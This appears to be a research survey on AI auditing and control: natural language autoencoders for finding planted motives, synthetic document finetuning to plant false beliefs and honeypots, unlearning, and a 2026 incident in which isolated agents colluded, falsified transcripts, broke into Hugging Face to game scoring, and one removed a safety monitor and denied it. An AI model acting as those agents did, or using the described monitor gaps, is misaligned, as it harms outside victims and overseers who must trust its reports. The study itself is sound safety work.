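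Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in Claude's NLAs. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the sentences and not in odd word choices. It doesn't show that the sentences are true, since a false claim keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

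A simpler worry is that the verbaliser ignores the model's processing and just guesses what text the model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three read the same text, but the NLA's descriptions differed, so the descriptions must have depended on something inside the models.

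Newer training methods reduce the number of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method also can't directly correct false claims about a model's reasoning, because the judging model can't check them.

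They found another sign that the reconstruction score is the wrong target. Every ability they tested improved early in training, but some, such as describing how a model had solved a maths problem internally, later got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. A company that trained its NLA until the score stopped rising could therefore end up with a less useful tool.

### An audit for a planted motive

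Researchers need models with known faults to test whether a tool helps people find unknown faults. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it. A model trained this way is called a model organism, as are the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' contest.

Anthropic's auditing game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models, which score AI answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that dozens of the model's odd habits had a single motive, which was to exploit what the model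 believed were known flaws in the scoring.

Auditors with NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without NLAs found it less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's description of the model's activations mentioned known reward model biases. The NLA's training text did not include the invented study, but the NLA was initialized from the model organism, which had learned about the study.

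That is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 audits would have a 94% chance of finding the motive at least once. In a real investigation, though, nobody would know which of the 20 reports to believe. The result also depended on which layer the NLAs were trained on. Those trained on a later layer described some of the model's individual biases but never the idea that connected them.

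### Planted faults and natural ones

A tool that finds a planted motive may not find one that arose during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on this question, and it is discouraging. The researchers collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Google's open model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma misread the code in only 1 of 30 attempts.

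They then gave an AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an NLA or one of two other tools for reading activations. None of the tools helped. On Gemma, the tools changed the predictor's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were similar with other predictor models and a second target model.

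The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because they leave something out of place. If a model has a secret word, the word appears in its activations when nothing in the conversation explains it. The cause of a natural mistake is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

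The same difference may explain some other good results. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to hide a secret word with the originals and recovered the word from most of them. That comparison works well when a small amount of extra training has added one new thing. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), what interpretability tools find in a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it, so success on one planted fault may not even carry over to another.

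But finding a hidden motive is a different task from predicting the effect of renaming a parameter. If a coding agent had come to care about avoiding oversight, thoughts about oversight might appear while it was fixing an unrelated bug, and they would look as out of place as the secret word. A motive acquired gradually over a long training run could be harder to find, though, because it could be more diffuse than one planted by a few thousand documents. Nobody has yet tested an NLA on a confirmed case of this kind.

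Anthropic has one good example of a natural fault, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions kept suggesting that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues later described the behaviour to two older Claude models, and the same cause was among the models' first three guesses in 16 of 20 attempts. The NLA helped, but the researchers might have found the cause from a good list of guesses alone.

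A fairer test would use faults that arose on their own and whose causes developers later confirmed in some other way. Auditors who didn't know the causes could investigate the affected versions of the model, some using an NLA and some not. Companies must already have several such cases on record.

### Costs and simpler methods

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so covering every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much longer transcripts, which agents often produce. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters, it took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the first stage.

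Bazzani and Mossing reduced the effort of reading long transcripts by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This worked well for finding passages where a model had made something up, because the signs were spread across the whole passage, but badly for finding secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and were diluted by the averaging. Short attacks were diluted in a similar way in Google's linear probe.

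Casper and Mindermann doubt that new ways of reading internal states beat simple methods, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and Anthropic's auditing game partly supports them. When the auditor could search the early training data where the invented study was planted, it found the study almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The investigations by Karvonen and colleagues, which involved only changing the prompt and observing the result, cost one or two dollars each and gave much clearer answers about causes than any of the tools did.

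Simple methods work only under certain conditions. Searching the training data helps only if the fault comes from identifiable documents, and changing the prompt helps only if investigators have already noticed the behaviour and can reproduce it. Asking the model works only if it answers honestly. None of these conditions holds for an agent that hides its aims and behaves well in every test, and such an agent is the main reason for wanting to read activations.

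Given these costs, the company with the coding agent could, for now, run a probe on every action, have a stronger model read what the probe flags, and use an NLA on the few dozen cases a day that reach a person. At 50 activations per case, 58 cases would take about 1.5 million tokens, which is affordable. Reviewers could then check any suspicious descriptions by other means. They should not be reassured if the NLA finds nothing, because auditors using one often missed a motive that was certainly there.

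## The view that editing models' beliefs deserves more work

Some researchers would like to choose what a coding agent believes, whereas tools that read its activations can at best reveal its beliefs. A company that could do this wouldn't need a test realistic enough to fool the agent, because it could train a copy of the agent to believe the test was real. The argument for more work on belief editing is that it could help with several problems at once and gets little attention outside Redwood Research's agenda.

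### Four uses for a chosen belief

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes four uses for editing a model's beliefs. Researchers could give model organisms specific beliefs about themselves or their situation, and overwrite dangerous knowledge with falsehoods. They could also set up honeypots, which are situations meant to expose a model with bad aims, and mislead an untrustworthy model about the security and monitoring around it.

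The last use matters most for control, because imperfect safeguards work much better against an agent that has to guess where the gaps are. False beliefs about the monitoring would make it harder for a model to find those gaps. The beliefs needn't be firm, since Wang and colleagues point out that making the model less sure of its situation is enough for this purpose.

They also tested a honeypot. They told a model to hide security flaws in users' code, and trained it to believe that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model then sometimes put these comments in its code, where a simple text search could have found them. This was a very easy case, because the model's harmful goal came from its instructions and it wasn't trying to hide it from the researchers. Stating the false claim in the instructions also worked. Oddly, the model recognised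 the claim as false when asked to weigh it against the truth, but acted on it anyway.

### What counts as believing

In this research, a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves as if the claim were true. Wang and colleagues leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. A company that wants to control an agent can mostly leave that question open too, because it cares about what the agent does. But the agent has to behave consistently in the situations that matter. The honeypot model acted on the false claim while coding but rejected it on reflection. That is good enough for a honeypot, but it might not be for an agent that spends days thinking about its work.

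### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) teaches a model a claim by training it to predict the next word in many documents, which is much the same way the model learned most of what it knows. Researchers could use it to try to make a model believe, for example, that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025.

1. They write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including who found the planet and how other astronomers reacted.
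2. They reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each fact, a second model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as news reports and lecture notes, and comes up with ideas for each kind.
4. The second model writes documents from these ideas, then revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
5. The researchers finetune the first model on the documents as if they were more of its original training text.
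6. They test whether the model now behaves as if the claim were true.

Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used SDF to build a model for studying cases where a model is aware of being tested but doesn't mention it. It used 11 key facts, with 75 kinds of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each kind. Each of the resulting 33,000 ideas led to between one and ten documents.

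The documents have to agree with each other. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts hadn't been given the description of the invented world, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. The documents also need variety, which is hard to get from a language model. One team of evaluators found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic documents. A model might learn to use such patterns to tell synthetic documents from real ones.

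### Which claims took hold

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of false claims, mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku but also on Llama 3.3 70B and two other models. Some were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, such as a $5 billion "Gateway project" in place of the real $500 billion Stargate project. Others were about earlier events, such as the claim that twelve countries bid for the 2034 football World Cup, when only Saudi Arabia did. The rest were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law, or that the results of sums depend on where you are.

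Four tests measured the model's belief in the false claim. The model answered multiple-choice questions about details of the claim, multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the false version, and open-ended questions on the subject. In the hardest test, it read full descriptions of both versions and reasoned about which was more likely to be true.

On the first three, the finetuned models' answers generally agreed with the false claims. On the fourth, the models did worse on less plausible claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve a physics problem, then identified it as wrong when shown it beside the true law. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF can plant all but the most implausible claims. Belief in the egregious claims stayed about the same across three Claude models of increasing ability.

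### Telling belief from pretence

A researcher who repeated part of the work with a false claim about honey found a serious weakness in these measures. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four when it was just told to pretend to believe the claim. That was higher than the finetuned version's score, even though a model that is pretending doesn't believe the claim in the sense that matters here.

The researcher then tried a test in which acting on a false belief would hurt the user, reasoning that a model trained to avoid harm would stop pretending to hold the belief. The results were unexpected, perhaps because the finetuning hadn't planted the claim very well. The reasoning behind the test was also doubtful, since another model, DeepSeek's R1, went along with harmful requests in a scenario while stating in its reasoning that the scenario was fictional.

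*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that checking whether SDF has worked is about as hard as checking any other belief of a model. Researchers know which belief they tried to plant, but not whether the model now holds it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed a more demanding set of tests. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods:

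- Prompting puts the claim in the model's instructions. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions for each claim and kept the one that worked best.
- Direct editing finds where the model's parameters store a fact and overwrites it. It works on short statements, for example by changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, so they had to break each invented world into single sentences.
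- SDF used 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

The first test was whether the model used the claim in related reasoning. A model that thinks cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the software for a smart oven and estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompting and SDF both did well, and direct editing mostly failed.

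The second test measured how well the beliefs resisted challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. Prompted models often gave in, while SDF models usually kept their beliefs, except for some of the egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens on a smaller model.

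The third test compared the planted claims with real knowledge inside the model. An ordinary truth probe, trained on true and false general knowledge, classified most of the claims planted by SDF as true. But it did the same for the prompted claims, which the model dropped under pressure, so a "true" label from this probe is weak evidence that the model believes a claim. In a stricter version, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a small model and trained probes specifically to separate true statements from false ones. These probes correctly classified most of the false claims. They missed only claims planted by SDF, namely every invented event after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it.

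| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related reasoning | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Keeps to the claim when challenged | Often not | No | Yes, except for some egregious claims |
| Resembles real knowledge under the stricter probes | No | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

The probes' ability to distinguish implanted claims doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on that. Still, if a simple classifier can detect the difference, a capable model might too. Of the three methods, only SDF looks good enough to build on, and it works best on claims that the model has little reason to doubt. A claim about how a company monitors its agents is probably of that kind, unless the agent can check it.

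### What should follow from a new planet

A real belief changes other beliefs. If a model comes to believe that astronomers discovered a planet in 2025, it should also become more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks. Let *R* be the planted claim and *B* the claim about textbooks. A consistent believer's confidence in *B* is:

P(*B*) = P(*R*) × P(*B* if *R*) + P(not *R*) × P(*B* if not *R*)

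Suppose the model starts out 10% confident in the discovery. It assigns a 90% probability to publishers updating the textbooks if there were a new planet, and 20% if there weren't. Its confidence in *B* should then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27%. If SDF raises its confidence in the discovery to 95%, its confidence in *B* should rise to about 87%. Its confidence that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins should not change.

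A researcher ran this kind of test on two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using probes to estimate the probability each model assigned to a statement. The planted claims were about a new dwarf planet, wrong advice on baking cakes, and mathematics that depends on location. For each claim, the researcher checked 20 statements that the claim should have made more likely.

| Planted claim | Model | Change in the claim itself | Average change in statements that should follow |
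|---|---|---|---|
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Baking advice | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Baking advice | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The planet claim was a poor test because the probes scored it at 0.94 and 0.85 before any training, so training could add little. The baking advice was more informative. The larger model became much more confident in it, but its related beliefs hardly changed. The smaller model's related beliefs did change, but so did some unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same.

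Slocum and colleagues got better results with a 70-billion-parameter model, whose false belief about gravity even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. They measured what the model wrote rather than what a probe detected, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from size. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, however, reports that SDF on factory farming, gig work and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes models expressed when asked directly, but not what they did in later tasks.

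Evaluators who use SDF have run into the same problem. Their models could recall a planted fact when asked but didn't use it in the test it was meant for. Writing the documents to resemble the test helped. That's a reasonable fix for a honeypot, where the company knows what the situation will be. It's less useful for misleading an agent about its safeguards, since nobody knows when the agent will start thinking about them.

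### One model for any claim

Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for each claim or set of claims, which makes it slow for an auditor with many ideas to test. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) tried to train one model that would believe whatever claim they placed in a special tag in its instructions. They finetuned it on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document, then tested it on claims that were not in the training data. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning.

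On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, a gain of about ten percentage points per tenfold increase. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably raised the scores. The beliefs were also weaker than those from ordinary SDF when a user pushed back.

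Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming the tag as its source. The model's scores went up, but the training could have taught it only to avoid mentioning the tag, just as penalising a model for bad plans in its reasoning may teach it to stop writing them down. They therefore also checked whether the model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up about as rarely for the planted claims as for true ones, which is some evidence that the model wasn't treating the planted claims as false without saying so.

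The method has yet to prove useful for auditing. Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to try to change whether a model thought it was in a test. This did not clearly work better than putting the same text in ordinary instructions or rewriting the test scenario, partly because the models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, and small models already tend to go along with what their instructions say. Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether behaviour changed, so they do not claim that the models believed statements about their own situation, even though those beliefs matter most for control.

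### Overwriting, unlearning and leaving out

Developers have three ways to keep dangerous knowledge from a model's users, or from the model itself. They can replace the knowledge with falsehoods, train the model to suppress it, or leave it out of the training data.

Wang and colleagues tried overwriting what models knew about four dangerous topics, including how to make a poison, with false information. The finetuned models still refused to discuss the topics at first, but when a jailbreak got past the refusals, they almost always gave the false information. Their general abilities were roughly unchanged, though their score on a standard safety test slipped from 0.96 to 0.90. One advantage of overwriting over the other methods is that an attacker who gets past the refusals may not realise the answer is wrong. But Wang and colleagues did not show that the true knowledge was gone, and a user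 could check the answer against other sources.

Unlearning mostly hides knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which an unlearned model's score on hazardous biology returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. According to the survey, unlearning can also make a model worse at harmless questions that contain terms from the forgotten material. A coding agent might therefore give a security engineer worse help because the question included one of those terms.

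*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that the knowledge returns so easily because existing methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's activations, and further training quickly restores those patterns. Changing the weaker patterns made the knowledge harder to recover.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also reports progress. It tested unlearning methods by retraining models on a tenth of the material they were supposed to have forgotten, then measuring how much of that material they could reproduce. Every method leaked less when its updates treated each table of parameters as a whole instead of changing every number separately. The best combination stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. However, the test made only one modest attempt at recovery, and a determined attacker would make many.

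Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without text about hazardous biology. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents. A more careful version, used in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that let the harmless ones back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models' other abilities didn't suffer.

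The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps usually defeat safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to overwrite that knowledge by training on synthetic documents at scale, but reported negative results.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. So filtering is a better safeguard for a model that people download and run with few other tools than for a company's own coding agent, which can search the web. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also probably make the agent worse at its job, since finding a security flaw and fixing one take much the same knowledge. Details of the company's own monitoring would be better to filter out, because the agent doesn't need them to write good code and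 the company can omit them without telling the agent anything false.

### What else the training changes

SDF can affect more than the chosen belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including actual places, Hogwarts, and places the researchers had made up. Models trained with ordinary SDF became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability.

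The experiments on small Llama models had a similar result. Training the larger model on false facts about the dwarf planet shrank the gap between the probabilities it gave to plainly true and plainly false statements from 0.88 to 0.73. The researcher attributed this to the false facts, but training on ordinary mathematics problems shrank the gap to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may be enough to cause the effect. Some models also stop ending their answers properly and continue into gibberish, which happened in 2% to 10% of one model's responses.

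Documents can also change what a model tends to do, which is a more worrying side effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its training scores answers. The documents contained no examples of the behaviour, but training on them could make it more or less common. Suppose a company trains its coding agent on thousands of documents about unmonitored computers where agents could do as they liked. If the agent then misbehaves, the documents may be the cause. A careful test would need a second copy of the agent trained on similar documents that left out the opportunity to misbehave, and a third trained on documents that described the opportunity without suggesting that any AI would take it.

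The same effect can be useful, and it doesn't depend on false claims. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles their developers wanted them to follow. This substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests of AI agents. Techniques for planting beliefs may prove more useful for aligning models than for deceiving them.

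### Does deceiving models cost trust?

Some researchers object to planting false beliefs because they want AI systems to be able to trust people. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that a company might want to make deals with a misaligned model, such as paying it to reveal its aims or to stop sandbagging. The model has little reason to accept unless it believes the company will pay. It is already in a poor position to judge this, because the company controls what it sees and remembers and constantly tests it with made-up scenarios.

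Critics of SDF think it makes this worse. A model has to expect some lies in what users tell it and in its original training data, which comes largely from the internet. Finetuning is one of the few channels in which developers choose every word. If developers lie there too, the critics say, a model has nothing left to rely on and may become suspicious of everything. There is also a moral objection. Nobody knows whether AI systems have interests that deserve consideration, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods.

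Wang and colleagues recommend caution outside research. They say a company that uses SDF on a widely deployed model should tell the model it has done so, without revealing which facts are false. Supporters compare this to a virology professor who warns students that the course contains some deliberate errors about dangerous topics. Most students would probably still trust the professor about everything else. Critics reply that the model would also learn from such a warning that its most reliable source of information is unreliable. The comparison seems fair for a few dangerous topics, but less fair for the model's own circumstances, where the model can't easily tell what the warning covers.

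Finnveden is less worried than the critics about the uses that matter for control. He thinks false information about dangerous topics, confusion about safeguards, and honeypots are different enough from negotiation that a company could allow them and still be believable when it offers a deal. These uses would also keep most of their value if the company disclosed them, because an agent that knows some of what it has read about the monitoring is false can't rely on any of it. Experiments that put models in all kinds of odd situations are a bigger problem, because a model that has been through enough of them might mistake a real offer for another experiment.

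He proposes three policies. Companies would not lie to models about deals, or test them with fake ones. They would reserve a particular piece of text, an "honesty string", for true statements. And they would compensate models that had helped people at a loss to themselves, especially if someone had deceived those models.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. Only designated staff could use the honesty markers, and the company would filter them out of everyone else's messages. A compliance officer would review the markers' use every quarter and publish a report. The company would also keep the parameters of its deployed models, and records of situations where it had deceived them, so that it could compensate them later. Forethought is unsure that this is the best approach and presents it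 as a starting point.

Good belief editing would undermine any such policy. A company that could make a model believe anything could make it believe that the company keeps its promises, and a clever model would realize this. Forethought hopes that public discussion of an honesty policy will help convince models, partly because advanced models may be able to tell real internet conversations from synthetic ones. If they can, SDF will probably stop working on them. If they can't, the public discussion is weaker evidence, though a model might still think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake it. Developers may therefore have to choose between being able to give a model false beliefs and being able to convince it that they keep their promises.

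## Is the shortage one of inventions or of use?

Belief editing and natural language autoencoders are new methods that few companies could rely on yet, but access limits, logs and ways to stop a program have existed for decades. When an AI system does damage, the tool that would have prevented it may not exist, or it may exist but not be in use.

Casper and Mindermann attribute much of the problem to tools going unused. They say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In child safety, for example, they consider the science comparatively mature. The main remaining tasks there are setting common standards, increasing adoption, and making safeguards that users can't easily remove, and only the last requires much invention.

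Others think the methods themselves are too weak. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI sees its problems as mostly "prosaic", the kind that ordinary engineering can fix. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as writing in December 2025 that most techniques for reading models' internals work poorly on large models acting as agents.

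The two sides partly have different kinds of agent in mind. Access limits and monitors work well against an agent that blunders or cheats openly, but much less is known about how well they work against one that plans around them. So it matters whether the incidents of 2026 resemble those safety researchers fear most.

### The July break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the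 scoring worked.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials.

Better isolation would probably have prevented most of this. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the supposedly isolated agents all had access to one component with a network connection, which security engineers would recognise as a classic mistake. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, which OpenAI couldn't have patched in advance. But Horatau says that modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, are built on the assumption that someone will eventually break out, so they have further barriers to limit the damage.

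Monitoring would probably have helped too. OpenAI's claim that its chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the agents is self-interested but plausible, given how many took part. A monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 agents would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one, if its misses were independent. Henry quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitor's alert would have come "more than a day before" the breach.

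A monitor might do worse against agents that expect to be monitored. These agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they extensively researched how to falsify those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Even a perfect monitor helps only if people act on its alarms. Sabin reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, well before the break-in, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission and an agent using a message board. According to Mowshowitz, staff who saw the message board didn't stop the work or report what they had seen to more senior staff.

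The problem was not a failure to measure capabilities either. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that hacking benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

Known tools would therefore probably have been enough to prevent the harm, but they wouldn't have removed the tendency behind it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Nobody has a reliable way to train this tendency out of a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation. Some of the remedy is ordinary,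 though, because an agent that could report a broken task and get credit for it would have less reason to cheat.

### What reviewers found in OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in how the company monitors its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, including to the company's code and the monitor's instructions. The researchers examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't cover changes that were already under way.

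Much of what the reviewers found was activity the monitor missed. When the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the reviewers' estimate that 75% to 94% of the agent activity of OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The figure was 99.2% for the company's internal Codex agents, but a fault left about 10% of those agents' activity unread from May to July. OpenAI's staff had noticed the fault before the reviewers arrived and fixed it while they were there.

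To close these gaps, OpenAI needed to run its existing monitor on more of its agents' work, which takes money and engineering time but no new method.

The reviewers also found that agents could, in principle, have avoided or defeated the monitor, and that one flaw could have hidden hundreds of actions. They couldn't check whether any agent had delayed its own monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't evaluated that claim. METR had also found several new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report, and METR (2026) says some have since been patched.

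Patching is ordinary security work, but these findings also partly support the view that the methods are too weak. Two people found several flaws in three weeks, and a team of agents with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability could search for much longer. METR wants a monitoring system to withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the agents it monitors. Nobody has a method for showing that a monitor meets that standard, so reviewers can only keep attacking it and see whether they run out of ideas.

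### What OpenAI changed

By late October, OpenAI had a monitoring system with several layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes probes on the models' activations, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a response by people. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current activity.

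Most of these parts were available before July. Google was already using probes in its products, and OpenAI had models reviewing its coding agents. A company was able to extend and combine these parts within a few months, which suggests that it had lacked motivation more than knowledge.

Containment was harder. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same month, explains that the company built offline environments for training and testing, put several barriers around them, and had its strongest models attack those barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one), reach the internet, and communicate between isolated tasks. A well-known tool, carefully applied, still had flaws, but OpenAI found them itself with models it already had. Known tools may be good enough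 if a company keeps attacking them with agents as capable as the ones they contain, though that is much more work than installing a sandbox.

### Logs, permissions and stopping an agent

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities, and its companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents. Most would be familiar to a security engineer. They include giving each agent the least access it needs, tracing its identity, keeping records that others can audit, and being able to interrupt it. Casper and Mindermann report that some of the principles already have good tools, while those for groups of agents still need research.

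Logs have to be complete, and the agent must not be able to change them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, but their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. The surrounding system can meet both requirements by recording each action as it happens and storing the record where the agent can't change it. This is standard practice in banking and many other industries.

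Reading the logs is harder. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, note that single transcripts often ran to millions of tokens and that the message board left behind about 1.2 million file fragments. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI in their analysis. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, so this task clearly needs a better method.

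Agents make access limits harder to apply. A company can give an agent a credential that works for one task and then expires. But the more varied an agent's work is, the harder it is to say in advance what access it needs, and people in a hurry tend to grant too much. Permission to alter safeguards should be the easiest to refuse, but Constantin mentions an Astra agent at OpenAI that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

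A single agent is easy to stop by ending its program, but stopping 1,200 that have pooled their discoveries takes more preparation. The company needs a current list of every agent it is running and who is responsible for each, and a single command that ends the runs and cancels all their credentials. It then has to remove anything the agents left behind. In July, a model in a separate test found and used access left over from earlier agents' activity. OpenAI's newsroom lists a tool called Control Room, announced in November, for tracking and stopping AI workloads (OpenAI's *Safety* page).

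When agents escape, outsiders also need to know whose they are. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police about the attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. With a common system for identifying agents, a victim could call the developer and ask it to shut the agents down, as long as they couldn't discard their identification.

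### Someone to answer the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it has the authority to stop the work and knows when to use it. Suppose that stopping an evaluation for a day costs a company an amount *S*, and that letting it continue could lead to a break-in costing an amount *B*. If stopping would prevent the break-in, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a break-in is greater than:

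*S* / *B*

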